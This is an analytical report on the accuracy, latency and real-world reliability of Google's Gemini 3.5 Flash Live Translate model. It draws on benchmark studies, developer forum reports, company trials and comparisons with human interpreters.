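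Babelfish's training may have added to the disagreement. It learned from another language model's translations, so it probably produces smooth, machine-like Chinese. A neural metric may score that style higher than a comparison with a human translator's wording would justify. This is a guess, and it would explain Babelfish's fall under BLEU better than Live Translate's rise.

The hotel example suggests another explanation for Live Translate. "I lost the key at the hotel" keeps nearly all of the reference's words but gets the meaning wrong. A system that mostly follows conventional wording but regularly gets one important word wrong would score fairly well on BLEU and badly on COMET. Some of the wrong words could also be transcription errors rather than mistranslations. If Google makes the transcript by running speech recognition on the finished audio, some Chinese characters could be replaced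 by others that sound the same, which a listener would never notice.

OpenAI's BLEU scores were low at least partly because its model put English punctuation in its Chinese output, which Deng and colleagues did not correct. With a single wrong comma, up to four of the four-character sequences that BLEU compares can fail to match the reference. But the model also trailed Live Translate on three of the four test sets for translation into English, where this problem shouldn't arise.

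On balance, COMET deserves more weight than BLEU, especially as CometKiwi ranks the same systems at the top and bottom. Live Translate probably made more serious mistakes between English and Chinese than Qwen and Seed. It is much less clear whether it did worse than OpenAI's model. Live Translate had higher COMET scores than OpenAI's model on the read sentences and lower ones on the long recordings. On CometKiwi, OpenAI's model scored higher on seven sets, but Live Translate scored slightly higher on the long RealSI recordings in both directions, by 67.8 to 67.5 and by 65.6 to 65.1.

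### How far to trust the test

All five researchers work for Timekettle, Xinjiang University or both. Timekettle makes translation earbuds and has an interest in Babelfish doing well, which is a good reason to discount Babelfish's lead. There is less reason to doubt the order of the commercial services, in which Timekettle has no obvious stake. The researchers also published the BLEU scores that make Babelfish look mediocre, and released the model so that others can check its results.

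The choice of languages matters more. Chinese companies have the most reason to perfect translation between English and Chinese, and on the long recordings all four Chinese systems outscored both American ones by COMET. Live Translate might do relatively better on a pair such as Spanish to Polish, but the study can't show whether it does. Qwen doesn't support thousands of the language combinations that Live Translate offers.

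Babelfish also had two advantages in the test. Its instructions name both languages, whereas Live Translate has to identify the source language from the audio, which is harder when a recording lasts only a few seconds. Babelfish's lag also counts only the audio it had to hear, as in the worked example above, and excludes computing time. For the commercial services, Deng and colleagues recorded when the text arrived, so those figures include network delay. They warn against comparing the two measures.

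They ran the test from mainland China and reached Google and OpenAI through proxies, intermediate servers that usually add delay. The Chinese services probably had a shorter route. This makes Live Translate's low lag on long recordings more convincing, because it was fastest despite the proxies. On single sentences it trailed Seed by up to a second or so, but its lag there may be due as much to the connection as to the model.

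A bad connection could have lowered the quality scores too. Deng and colleagues scored an empty reply as an empty translation but excluded it from the lag measurement, so a service that sometimes returned nothing would look less accurate but no slower. They don't report how many replies were empty. A few failures would greatly affect the scores for long recordings, since the three sets contain only 41 recordings in total.

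Some of OpenAI's scores are estimates. Its model returned valid results for only part of CoVoST 2, so the researchers extrapolated from how the other five systems scored on that part and on the whole. The extrapolation changed the COMET scores by about half a point at most. On CoVoST 2 into English, OpenAI's model gets an estimated 65.8 and Live Translate 66.0, effectively a tie. The researchers also subtracted about 0.54 seconds, which they attributed to an overloaded server, from one of OpenAI's lags.

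### Scoring the voice

The test's most serious weakness is that Deng and colleagues scored text. People who use Live Translate through headphones listen to the translation, and good text doesn't guarantee good speech. In scores listed by He and colleagues, an older Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-Omni, got 34.9 BLEU for the text of its English-to-Chinese translations, but only 8.0 when researchers transcribed its speech and scored the transcript. A gap this large is unusual, since the two scores are within a few points of each other for most of the other models listed, but only testing the speech can reveal it.

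*A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation*, by three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a method for scoring long recordings in several steps. The method needs only audio from the system being tested.

The tester first runs speech recognition on the translated speech, and alignment software then finds when each recognised word ends. The result is one long stream of text, so software splits it into sentences and matches them by meaning to the original sentences. One original sentence may match two translated ones, or none if the translation system skipped it.

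Each matched group then gets a quality score and a lag. The lag formula resembles LAAL, but it uses the time when the listener has heard a word, not when its text arrived. A skipped or invented sentence gets the lowest possible quality score but doesn't count towards the lag.

The matching itself introduces errors. In a test on English talks translated into Chinese, the researchers' preferred method matched 90.9% of segments correctly. An alternative called SoftSegmenter matched 79.1% correctly and often attached the end of one sentence to the next. Deng and colleagues also had to match sentences for their long recordings, using different software, so some of the errors in those scores may come from the matching.

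The Carnegie Mellon researchers didn't test Live Translate, but their results for Seed show that scoring only the text of a translation can miss problems with the speech. When Seed translated from English into Japanese, its speech was so poor that two speech recognition programs each got more than 27% of the characters wrong, measured against Seed's own text output. In Chinese the error rate was about 5%.

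They also found that speech can fall increasingly far behind when the translation takes longer to say than the original. Seed's Chinese sentences were usually half a second to 2.5 seconds shorter than the English ones, and it kept up. Japanese sentences were up to three seconds longer, and the translation of a ten-minute talk finished more than 200 seconds behind the speaker. The five talks in the set contain 468 sentences, or about 94 each, so an extra two seconds per sentence adds up to just over three minutes if the system never catches up.

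This affects how to interpret Live Translate's lag of about two seconds. Deng and colleagues measured Seed's text output on separate sentences from the same set of talks and found a lag of 2.10 seconds into Chinese. The Carnegie Mellon method, applied to Seed's speech in the uncut talks, gave 5.3 seconds. The difference comes partly from the formula and the longer recordings, but it shows how much faster a speaking system can appear when only its text is timed. Live Translate's audio could keep up with its text or fall behind it. A test into Japanese or German, where the translation isn't as short, would help to settle this.

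Testing the voice requires another kind of measure. He et al. use one score for how similar two voices are and another for how closely the translation follows the rhythm and intonation of the original. Both would be suitable for testing Live Translate's voice transfer.

### Tests in other languages

Gradium, a company that sells speech models, compared Live Translate with its own system and OpenAI's in all 20 translation directions between English, French, German, Spanish and Portuguese. It used recordings of everyday conversation about topics like holidays and the weather. The average lag was 2.9 seconds for Live Translate, 3.0 for Gradium's system and 3.6 for OpenAI's.

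Gradium measured translation quality with BLEU and MetricX, a neural metric from Google that predicts how many points human judges would take off for errors. Its own model scored better than Live Translate on both. It also beat OpenAI's model on BLEU but was level with it on MetricX, so OpenAI's model probably beat Live Translate on MetricX.

This test isn't enough to rely on alone, because Gradium sells one of the three systems, hasn't released the recordings, and took its quality scores from a model that outputs text and its lag from one that speaks. Gradium also advertises the "lowest latency", although Live Translate is a tenth of a second faster in Gradium's own chart. That makes the result somewhat more credible, since a company has little reason to invent a result that contradicts its slogan. The results also broadly match the Babelfish test, with Live Translate faster than OpenAI's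 model and probably somewhat less accurate by a neural metric, this time in European languages.

Some other results aren't relevant to Gemini 3.5 Flash Live Translate, though they may appear to be. For example, *I benchmarked OpenAI's new GPT-Realtime-Translate against four other live translation systems*, by Saleh, a founder at the rival developer VoiceFrom, reports that Google Meet was the fastest of the five systems but had by far the worst accuracy.

 

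Saleh describes OpenAI's model as new, so the test probably dates from May 2026, when Meet still ran Google's older translation system. The poor accuracy result therefore probably applies to that system, not to Live Translate. The test is more useful for showing that reported lag can differ for the same model. It found a median of 5.4 seconds between a spoken phrase and the start of its translation for OpenAI's model, while Gradium reported an average lag of 3.6 seconds.

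*阿里千问发布同声传译大模型 Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate，支持原文译文同帧同出* (杨, 2026) says that Alibaba tested its own model on FLEURS in 70 translation directions and reported that it beat the leading current systems on quality, lag, speech recognition and speech synthesis. The report doesn't name those systems, so it gives no score for Live Translate. OpenAI quotes a customer, the Indian voice company BolnaAI, whose tests in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu found 12.5% fewer word errors with GPT-Realtime-Translate than with any other model. OpenAI published this result in May, before developers could use Live Translate.

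That leaves most of Google's 76 languages without an outside score that is easy to find, though testing them would cost little. FLEURS contains the same sentences in about 100 languages. At ten seconds each, the 646 English recordings that Deng and colleagues used would take less than two hours to play. Translating them with Live Translate would cost about $4 for one language, or about $300 for all 75 languages other than English.

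## Reports from developers, companies and users

Deng and colleagues scored the text that Live Translate returned. Developers who use the model in their products also have to listen to its speech, sometimes for hours, and a few have found faults that a text score would miss. Most of their reports are on Google's developer forum. A post there can establish that a fault exists, but the forum doesn't show how common any fault is, because developers whose apps work have little reason to post.

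### Church services

The most thorough post, *Field report*, comes from developers who translate 60- to 90-minute Spanish church services into English. They had used the model since its launch week. On 1 and 2 July 2026 they rechecked their findings with small separate test programs and real sermon audio, so a bug in their own app is unlikely to explain the findings.

Their first problem was starting a session. Google's guide placed the request for transcripts inside a group of general settings, but when the developers sent it that way, the server closed the connection with an error about an unknown field. The request worked once they moved it out of the group, which takes a minute for anyone who knows the fix.

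The developers also tried to choose the voice. They requested Kore, one of Google's preset female voices, for a sermon by a male preacher, so that they could hear whether the setting worked. The English came out in a male voice resembling the preacher's. They got the same result on 10 June and 2 July. Google doesn't list a voice setting for Live Translate, so the model may not support one. The developers complained that the server accepted the setting without an error, so they had to listen to the output to find out that it had no effect.

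In one uninterrupted session of about ten minutes, the voice it did produce changed character after a few minutes, and the developers heard this happen on several dates. Google acknowledges that voices can shift after a long pause, but the developers don't mention whether a pause came first. Two new sessions with the same audio started with similar voices, so starting a new session might bring the original voice back, though the model would lose the context from earlier in the sermon.

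According to McNeal, Google claims that the successor leads in consistent voice output. It also offers preset voices, so it may solve both problems.

Session resumption matters for long events because a 90-minute service would need about nine ten-minute connections. On 20 June, the server closed the connection when the developers requested resumption or compression. On 2 July, it accepted both, and they resumed a session after the server warned that it was about to disconnect. They didn't know whether Google had officially added support or might remove it again, so they asked before building on it.

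They also asked for a way to control how fast the translated voice speaks. Without one, an app can play the audio slightly faster to catch up. If ten seconds of translation are waiting to play and more keeps arriving at normal speed, playing it 10% faster clears the backlog in 100 seconds. This works only for audio that has already reached the app, so it can't help if the model itself is late.

Despite their complaints, the developers called the model "a great fit for our use case", because live services need continuous translation in a voice like the speaker's. Their praise is more credible than an advertisement because they also listed problems, but they give no measure of accuracy. They don't mention wrong translations or say whether they checked for them. Google had not replied in the thread by 26 July.

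### Missing words, the wrong language and long delays

Another developer was building a Chrome extension that translates video calls between English and Portuguese. In a forum post, the developer reports that the translated audio cut off the last word or two of about 90 to 95% of sentences translated into Portuguese. When a speaker introduced himself as Daniel Rodrigues, the audio stopped at "Rodri". The written translation was usually complete.

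The developer got the same result with several methods of playing the audio. Playing every piece the server sent, including silence, didn't restore the missing words, and the connection stayed open throughout. This is good evidence that the extension received incomplete audio and wasn't just playing it badly.

The cause of the incomplete audio is unclear. The extension reliably translated the user's Portuguese into English with the same model, but that speech came from a microphone, while the English speech it translated into Portuguese came from a browser tab. The fault could therefore depend on the language or on something about the captured sound. Playing the same English speech into the microphone and translating it into Portuguese would help to separate these explanations.

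The developer also points to similar reports about Google's conversational audio models. One of these reports had gathered about 40 confirmations over eight months. Live Translate may have the same bug, though nobody from Google confirms this in the post.

A listener who hears "the meeting has moved to" and then silence doesn't learn the new time or place, but a text score would not reflect this.

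*gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview intermittently outputs English instead of configured target language* describes a different fault, one that would show up in a text score. A developer set Spanish as the target and spoke English. The model correctly translated "Let's get out of here", but for "I want to go to the cinema" it output the English words "I want to go to the". The developer estimates that about half of all utterances came out in English, and the same phrase could work in one session and fail in another.

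The post lists only four phrases, two of which failed, and doesn't give the total number tested, so the 50% figure could come from a very small sample. All four phrases are short, and one is the single word "Because", which gives the model little context.

A lost language setting wouldn't fully explain the fault. English is the default target, but the developer had turned echo off, so a model that had fallen back to English should have stayed silent when the speech was English. The transcript of the developer's speech sometimes came out as German, which suggests that language detection was also failing. Google says detection errors should affect only the transcript. This developer's sessions had both wrong transcripts and wrong translations, but the post doesn't show whether they occurred on the same phrases.

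The church developers reported nothing like this, but they were translating into English, so they would not have noticed if the model sometimes produced English by mistake.

Delay can be a problem even when the translation is right. One team provides live translation of lectures, sermons and other events for international members of its community. In *Gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview started having long audio and text translation delays*, the team reports that its service on Google's free tier stopped working properly on 25 August 2026. Translation sometimes began normally and then stopped while the speaker continued. In some tests the missing part arrived more than a minute later, so a listener could still be hearing the end of the sermon while the congregation was singing.

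The team ran the same app with the same audio and network on the paid tier and couldn't reproduce the problem, so the free tier was probably the cause. Google may give free users less computing capacity when demand is high; the team asked about this but couldn't confirm it. It moved all its sessions to the paid tier, where a 90-minute service costs about $3.31 per language.

The team had trouble detecting the delays automatically because the connection stayed open and the server returned no error. An app could raise an alarm if speech is coming in but no translation has come out for, say, 15 seconds. With echo off, however, the model is also silent when someone speaks the target language, so some alarms would be false.

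### Conference interpreting without a glossary

Developers building an interpreting platform for conferences found Live Translate's quality and latency "excellent" but couldn't use it because it accepts neither a glossary nor instructions. They explain in *Seeking guidance on building a low-latency AI-powered simultaneous interpretation platform* that their customers need their own terminology, with a different glossary for each event.

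Suppose an insurance company holds a conference in English for its Polish staff, and a speaker mentions a "claims handler". The model could reasonably translate this as *likwidator szkód* or *specjalista ds. likwidacji szkód*. But if the company uses only one of these terms in its contracts and training materials, listeners who hear the other may think the speaker means a different job. The model can't work out from general knowledge which term the company prefers.

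The damage is also greater at a conference than in a conversation, because three hundred people wearing headphones can't interrupt the speaker to ask about an odd word, as Tom can with Marta. If the word is the subject of the talk, they will hear it for 40 minutes, many of them while looking at slides that use the correct term.

The developers then tried Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a conversational model that does accept instructions, and put their glossary in the prompt. Its translations were less fluent, and it often waited before speaking and paused during long speeches. They concluded that it behaved more like an assistant than an interpreter, which suggests that a prompt isn't enough to make a conversational model translate continuously.

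An app could correct known terms in Live Translate's transcript before displaying it, but the audience would still hear the wrong term, which would no longer match the captions.

The developers asked whether Google planned to add a glossary. They had received no reply by 24 August 2026.

Their praise is hard to compare with the Babelfish test, in which Live Translate often had the lowest quality scores, because they don't name the languages they tested or explain how they judged the translations. English to Chinese may also be one of the model's weaker pairs. They were comparing it with an assistant that struggled to interpret at all. Still, they had decided not to use Live Translate, so they had no reason to flatter it.

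### Grab and CJ ENM

Google's own examples of companies using the model are less informative. In its launch post, Google said that Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Southeast Asia, was testing Live Translate for calls between drivers and travellers at pickup points. Drivers and travellers make more than 10 million voice calls a month through Grab.

*Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Live Translate With Real-Time Speech-to-Speech Capabilities*, an article in the language-industry magazine MultiLingual, says Grab is evaluating the model to support communication "across its 10 million monthly voice calls". That figure is Grab's total number of calls, though the wording could suggest that all of them were part of the trial. Google didn't reveal how many were. Most of the 10 million calls are probably between people who already share a language.

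A rough calculation shows how much the distinction matters. A one-minute call needs two sessions. If both microphones stay on and the two people together speak for the whole minute, Google's list prices come to

2 × $0.00525 + 1 × $0.0315 = $0.042.

Translating all 10 million calls would cost $420,000 a month. If only one call in 100 needed translation, it would cost $4,200.

Pickup calls would be a demanding test. A traveller may be standing beside a busy road, trying to describe which entrance of a shopping centre they are at, and the important words are often local names. If each person waits about four seconds for the end of the other's translation, a question and its answer take eight seconds longer than they would in a shared language. That delay is minor if the two people couldn't otherwise talk, but a driver who can't stop for long may notice it.

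Grab could measure whether the translation works, without rating individual sentences, by randomly offering it on some calls between people who speak different languages. It could then compare how often drivers find their passengers, how long that takes, and how many rides are cancelled with and without the offer. Neither Google nor Grab appears to have published such results since June, or to have announced which languages the trial covers.

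CJ ENM, a South Korean entertainment company, also tried the model before launch. Google reports that CJ ENM, the developer platform LiveKit and others gave positive feedback on quality, accuracy and latency, but Google doesn't describe what they translated or how they assessed it. CJ ENM is probably interested because it sells films and television programmes abroad. A model suited to live speech may not be the best one for finished programmes, though, because a dubbing team can wait hours for a better translation and correct it before anyone hears it.

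MultiLingual adds that the early partners, who also included Agora and Vision Agents, reported better latency, accuracy and language detection. The article gives no figures or point of comparison. LiveKit, Agora and Vision Agents provide tools for building voice apps with Google's model, so they benefit if more developers adopt it.

Google chose which companies and comments to include in its launch post. The feedback shows that some companies were satisfied with what they tried, but it is much weaker evidence of quality than the forum praise because a partner with a bad result wouldn't have appeared in the post.

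### In the Translate app

People can use the model through the Google Translate app. They connect headphones to a phone, open the app and tap "Live translate", which 9to5Google says is in the bottom-left corner. The app then plays the translation while the other person is speaking.

The translation works with any headphones. Google also introduced a listening mode on Android for people who don't have headphones with them. The user holds the phone to their ear, as on a call, and hears the translation through the earpiece. Google's example is a tourist who hears a Spanish tour guide translated into English without disturbing the rest of the group.

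9to5Google reported that users of the earlier headphone beta could pick a language or let the app detect it, then point the phone at the person talking. Pointing the phone is difficult in listening mode because the phone has to stay at the user's ear. On a noisy street, the model might therefore pick up a guide's voice less clearly than it would if the user wore headphones, though Google has published no comparison.

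Hands-on tests by established news outlets are hard to find. Android Authority called the results "fairly impressive" at launch, but it was judging Google's own demonstrations of dubbed video and translated talks, which Google could have rehearsed and selected. Gadget Hacks noted on launch day that no independent tests existed. Google had cited a leading result on WMT25, but that benchmark covers translation of written text. Gadget Hacks listed noisy audio, overlapping speakers and less widely used languages as open questions. The Babelfish test doesn't resolve them, since it covers only English and Chinese and mostly uses clean recordings of one person.

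Google published some scores for Live Translate in a December evaluation of its successor. GeekRadar reports the results for 1,500 speech segments, which Google translated with both models through the Live API.

| | Live Translate | Gemini 4 Live Translate |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the translation starts | 3.20 s | 1.83 s |
| Average lag per word | 4.00 s | 4.81 s |
| Translation quality, out of 1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

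The quality score, which comes from an automatic check for translation errors, supports Google's claim that the new model is more accurate. In the test, the new model starts sooner than the old one but delivers the average word 0.8 seconds later. Google's advertised start time doesn't reflect this later delivery.

Live Translate also seems to fall further behind the speaker after it starts. The 3.20 seconds include the time the speaker takes to say the first word. If the translation begins with that word, the lag for that word must be less than 3.20 seconds, yet the average lag is 4.00 seconds. Adaptive timing could explain this, as could a backlog that grows because the translation takes longer to say than the original.

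Four seconds is about twice the lag that Deng and colleagues measured on long recordings, but they timed text and used a different formula. People listening through headphones will probably experience a lag closer to Google's figure, plus any delay from the phone and its connection.

The delay is tolerable for a tourist on a guided tour but requires some patience in conversation. GeekRadar advises people to wait for the last translated phrase before they answer, even if the first one came quickly. Waiting matters more with the successor, because a prompt start can make the whole translation seem nearly instant.

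### In Google Meet

Meet's older system translated only to and from English, and users had to choose one language pair for the whole meeting. If Lena spoke German, Carlos spoke Spanish and Tom spoke English, it could translate between Tom and Lena or between Tom and Carlos, but not both. It couldn't translate between Lena and Carlos at all.

With Live Translate, each person turns on translation for themselves. Google said when it widened access in October that Meet detects each speaker's language and translates it into the listener's preferred one. Lena now hears both Tom and Carlos in German. If she understands English well, she can add it to a list of languages she doesn't want translated. She will then hear Tom's real voice, and only Carlos will be translated.

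Meet also shows captions that match the translated audio. They help if Lena mishears a word, but she can't use them to catch a mistranslation, because they show the same translation she hears.

Participants can choose whether Meet translates their speech for others and can change this at any time. The choice matters because the translation imitates their voice. When Google (2026) introduced an administrator control for the older system in January, it said that everyone in a meeting would see when someone had turned translation on. Google doesn't mention this notice in its October announcement, but it does state there that it neither stores voice data nor trains models on participants' voices.

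Translation is limited to 90 minutes per meeting if the organiser has a basic eligible plan, and to eight hours if they have a more expensive one. Translation doesn't work in recordings, live streams, meetings with client-side encryption or calls that people join by telephone.

The most awkward restriction affects groups who share a room. Suppose Lena and four colleagues join from a conference room with Google's meeting hardware. They can hear Tom in German, but Meet won't translate what they say for him. Google (2026) listed the same restriction for the older system in April, so the new model didn't remove it. The colleagues could bring laptops instead, but translation doesn't work with adaptive audio, the Meet feature that lets several laptops in one room work together as a microphone and speaker. Each person would probably have to join separately with a headset.

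Google hasn't published usage or satisfaction figures for the Meet feature. Independent reviews are also scarce. Reviewers had little time to write them because Google began moving individual subscribers to the successor model less than six weeks after the October release. Anyone who tests Meet now will need to find out which model is translating before applying the results to Live Translate.

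## Comparisons with human interpreters and tests of whole conversations

No published study appears to compare Live Translate with human interpreters. The closest evidence comes from tests of similar systems, which can only suggest where Live Translate is likely to do well or badly.

*Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026), the most detailed recent test, compares five commercial systems with 26 people interpreting from English into Chinese. Ding considered Google Meet but left it out, describing its speech translation at the time of the test, February 2026, as a desktop-only beta for certain paying subscribers. Including Meet would have revealed little about Live Translate anyway, because Meet still ran Google's older system, which didn't support Chinese.

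### Interpreters and machines on the same speeches

The five systems were the translation features in Tencent Meeting and Microsoft Teams, and three interpreting products, Youdao, iFlyrec and Doubao. Ding labels them A to E at random, so readers can't tell which product got which score. The human interpreters were 14 professionals, with an average of ten years' experience, and 12 graduate students of interpreting.

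Everyone worked from the same two recordings: a prepared speech about AI by Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, and an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Ding slowed both by 10% and took two consecutive parts from each. The interpreters learned the topic only when they arrived and had no preparation materials. They could see live English captions during half of the performances.

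Two experienced conference interpreters, one of them Ding, divided each part into about 25 key messages and judged whether each message would reach a listener. A major error distorts or loses the message, while a minor error makes it less precise. Five minor errors count as one major error, the same ratio as in AutoMQM. In the second part of the speech, System B made 5 major errors and 10 minor ones, so its score was

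5 + 10 / 5 = 7.0.

Lower scores are better.

| | Speech, part 1 | Speech, part 2 | Interview, part 1 | Interview, part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals (average) | 11.1 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| Students (average) | 19.3 | 16.6 | 11.8 | 15.7 |
| System B | 7.0 | 7.0 | 14.4 | 17.4 |
| System E | 8.8 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.4 |
| System C | 10.4 | 15.8 | 15.0 | 18.2 |
| System D | 26.2 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
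| System A | 29.8 | 34.8 | 20.8 | 22.4 |

On the speech, System B beat 22 of the 26 interpreters in the first part and 21 in the second. On the interview, it beat only three in the first part and six in the second. It made roughly twice as many errors as on the speech, while the professionals made fewer. The two weakest systems also made fewer errors on the interview, but they still didn't beat any of the interpreters.

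The raters also scored how correct and natural the Chinese was, on a scale from 30 to 90. The professionals averaged between 70 and 75 on every part. The best system, E, scored 65 and 70 on the speech but 60 and 55 on the interview, where no system outscored any human.

Machines and humans also made different kinds of errors. In the second part of the speech, System B made four major errors of meaning or logic, while the eight best interpreters averaged 1.2. Those interpreters left out about ten minor details each, and System B left out none. Ding argues that distortions may be riskier than omissions because they leave listeners with a false belief and no warning, rather than just less information. This is plausible, but Ding didn't test it on listeners.

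Some of the distortions are mistakes that people rarely make. When Amodei described the steady improvement of AI models as a "march", four of the five systems translated the word as the month of March, but none of the interpreters did. When Amodei said "thank you for having me" and the interviewer replied "Not at all", System B merged the two into a sentence thanking someone for not having them attend in person. None of the five systems separated the speakers. Two people sharing a phone with Live Translate could have the same problem.

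Ding traced four of System B's five major errors in the second part of the speech to faulty speech recognition, but only two of its 11 major errors in the first part of the interview. A direct speech-to-speech model might avoid some recognition errors because it doesn't have to produce a transcript before translating, but it wouldn't obviously be better at interpreting "march".

The difference between the speech and the interview is large, but it comes from only one recording of each. The interview was also faster, at about 170 words per minute compared with 140 for the speech, and had two speakers, so lack of preparation may not be the main reason the systems struggled. The raters could probably recognise some of the machine output, especially in the interview, and may have judged it more harshly.

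Other conditions favoured the machines. Both recordings have native speakers with standard accents, and the interpreters did not get to prepare as they normally would. Captions seem to have helped the interpreters who had them. In the first part of the speech, System B beat all seven professionals who worked without captions but only three of the seven who had them.

None of this shows where Live Translate would rank in the table. It had lower COMET scores than ByteDance's Seed model in the Babelfish test, and Doubao is also a ByteDance product, but nobody can link the two tests because Ding's labels are random. Playing Ding's recordings to Live Translate would cost about a dollar, but paying experts to score the output would be expensive.

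*Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair* (Korybski, Figiel and colleagues, 2026) compared two leading services with human interpreters between Polish and English at a simulated event in June 2025. According to Ding, the humans again did better, with professionals first, students second and the machines last. When a speaker made a correction mid-sentence, accredited interpreters edited it smoothly, while the machines' output became incoherent or lost much of the content.

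### Why good interpreting can score badly

Interpreters don't translate every word. If a speaker repeats a point, an interpreter may translate it only once and use the time to catch up. A metric that compares the result with a full translation can lower the score for this omission.

Suppose a museum guide makes an announcement in German, and the reference translation is "The museum closes at five today, and I repeat, it closes at five".

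| Translation | BLEU |
|---|---|
| The museum closes at five today | 31 |
| The museum closes at nine today, and I repeat, it closes at nine | 67 |

The first translation contains all the information visitors need. All its word sequences match the reference, but it has 6 words to the reference's 13, so BLEU's penalty for short translations multiplies its score by e^(1 − 13/6), or about 0.31. The second translation has the wrong closing time but scores more than twice as high.

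Neural metrics can produce a similar error. *EviSI* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one system condensed a repeated warning without losing its main message. Human raters ranked that system's output first, but two versions of COMET scored a wordier output higher.

Yan and colleagues, from the Chinese technology company Huawei and Xiamen University, designed EviSI to accept faithful condensing. Before it sees any translation, a language model lists the key facts and events in the original speech and rates their importance from 1 to 3. It then checks each translation for errors in facts, events, logic and fluency, and removes duplicate reports of the same error. A fixed formula subtracts points from 100. For a fact, the deduction is

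4 × importance × loss,

where the loss is 0 for a faithful paraphrase, 0.5 for a partial match, 0.8 for a missing fact and 1 for a contradiction.

If the closing time has an importance of 3, changing it to nine loses 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 points. Leaving it out loses 9.6, and mentioning it once instead of twice loses none. The penalty for a false time is therefore only slightly larger than the penalty for a missing one. That difference looks too small if Ding is right about distortions.

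EviSI was tested against professional interpreters' ratings of six unnamed commercial systems on 339 recordings. The six systems form 15 pairs, and from English into Chinese, EviSI ranked the two systems in every pair in the same order as the interpreters did. BLEU, calculated sentence by sentence, matched the interpreters on 12 pairs and COMET on nine, while guessing would match on seven or eight. From Chinese into English, EviSI and BLEU each matched on 11 pairs, and the versions of COMET matched on eight or nine.

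These results weaken the case for trusting COMET over BLEU in the Babelfish test, which covered the same two languages. Live Translate did much better by BLEU in that test, at least into Chinese. But the results don't show that BLEU is the better guide either, because its lead over COMET largely disappeared when Yan and colleagues measured agreement separately for each set of recordings and averaged the figures.

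EviSI needs more testing, because Yan and colleagues had no independent data to try it on. On one of the nine sets, its ranking was almost unrelated to the interpreters' ranking, while the ranking from one version of COMET closely matched the interpreters'.

A lenient metric can also give too high a score, because some omissions are failures. In Ding's test, the eight interpreters who did best on the second part of the speech averaged 1.5 major omissions each and mostly left out details. The eight who did worst averaged 9 and lost whole messages.

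### Whether a conversation works

A translation can contain mistakes and still be useful. A taxi driver who hears "I forgot key in hotel" will know to turn round despite the bad grammar. People can also clear up misunderstandings by asking again, for example if they hear that a delivery will arrive on 30 February.

A conversation can also fail when the translation is accurate. Suppose Tom asks a Japanese supplier to deliver by Friday and hears "That would be difficult". The words may be an exact translation, but in Japanese business they often amount to a polite refusal. Tom may think the supplier is working on the problem and wait for goods that aren't coming. Fantinuoli (2026), in *Bridging the Usability Gap*, uses the term "accuracy illusion" for systems that look accurate on paper but don't support smooth interaction.

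Haznitrama and Oh (2026), two researchers from the South Korean university KAIST, tried to measure this in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*. They tested ten text-only interpreter setups, seven using language models and three using dedicated translation systems, including Google Translate. They did not test Live Translate. The main test had 5,624 scenarios based on film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean.

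Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a checklist for each scenario, with about 16 yes-or-no questions on average. The questions cover basic meaning, purpose and tone, and social fit, such as the right level of politeness. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the main judge, although it was one of the ten setups. The researchers compared its scores for its own translations with the scores that models from two other companies gave them, and found no sign that it favoured itself.

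All ten setups did best on meaning, worse on purpose and tone, and worst on social fit. In one example, Google Translate produced a Korean translation of an Indonesian line about being unable to change the past. CometKiwi ranked this in its top quarter, but the translation met only 2 of the 23 checklist criteria because it sounded cold where the situation called for warmth.

Such disagreements were common even for a strong model. Of Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations in CometKiwi's top quarter, 10.7% met no more than 60% of their criteria, while 62% of those in the bottom quarter met at least 90%. GEMBA-MQM, a metric that uses a language model to find errors much as AutoMQM does, did no better. A good AutoMQM score for Live Translate would therefore not show that people can converse successfully through it.

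The researchers also tested six-turn conversations. In the scripted version, each person's lines were fixed, regardless of how they were translated. In the simulated version, language models played both people and replied to the translations they received. The two versions gave similar scores. In the scripted version, the three strongest setups met 92 to 94% of the criteria for individual turns, and the two weakest met 45 to 47%. All five scored slightly lower when the judge considered the conversation as a whole.

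Instructions made a larger difference. On about 1,090 difficult scenarios, seven models met an average of 36.4% of the criteria when they were only asked to translate. A description of the situation raised this to 40.3%, and detailed guidance on the purpose of the conversation and the two cultures raised it to 51.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 40.3% to 75.2%.

Developers can't brief Live Translate in this way. Unlike a text-only system, it can pick up the speaker's tone of voice, which may partly make up for the lack of a briefing.

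Tests with simulated users leave out much of what makes a translated conversation hard. Simulated users read text, so they never wait four seconds for an answer, talk over the translation or struggle to understand a strange voice. They also have nothing at stake, so a model playing a supplier may reply calmly to a sentence that would offend a real supplier. In the main test, simulated users broke character and refused to answer in 6.7 to 12.6% of the Bengali replies, depending on the setup.

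The percentages also depend on the judge. Native speakers of the target languages agreed with Gemini on 75.4% of the answers they checked, though they hadn't seen the original lines. In three of the four languages, Gemini was an estimated 12 to 19 points stricter than they were. The order of the setups is probably more reliable than the scores.

Haznitrama and Oh rejected another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it tended to agree with whatever the question suggested. When they reversed the questions so that the opposite answer was correct, its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 38.6%. EviSI's use of the same model to find errors is another reason for caution, although that task is different.

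### Where interpreters and developers disagree

FIT, the International Federation of Translators, represents more than 65,000 translators, interpreters and terminology specialists. It opposes replacing interpreters with "unsupervised, unrevised machine interpreting" because of the risk of errors. That wording seems to leave room for supervised systems, although nobody can revise a live spoken translation before the audience hears it. AIIC, the association of conference interpreters, similarly presents AI as a tool that can't replace human understanding and cultural sensitivity in its publicity campaign *M.A.S.T.E.R. the Message, not the Code*.

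Both bodies represent people who could lose work to these systems, so they aren't neutral. Ding's interview results support their caution about unscripted speech, but the results for the prepared speech are harder to reconcile with a general claim that machines can't do interpreters' work.

Individual interpreters have to decide case by case how to respond to requests for AI interpreting. *When the Client Asks You to Provide AI Interpreting* (rpstranslations, 2026) describes a client who received a quote for human interpreters and then asked for one based on AI. The blogger, a consultant interpreter, doesn't offer AI interpreting and advised against it for that event after listening to the client's needs.

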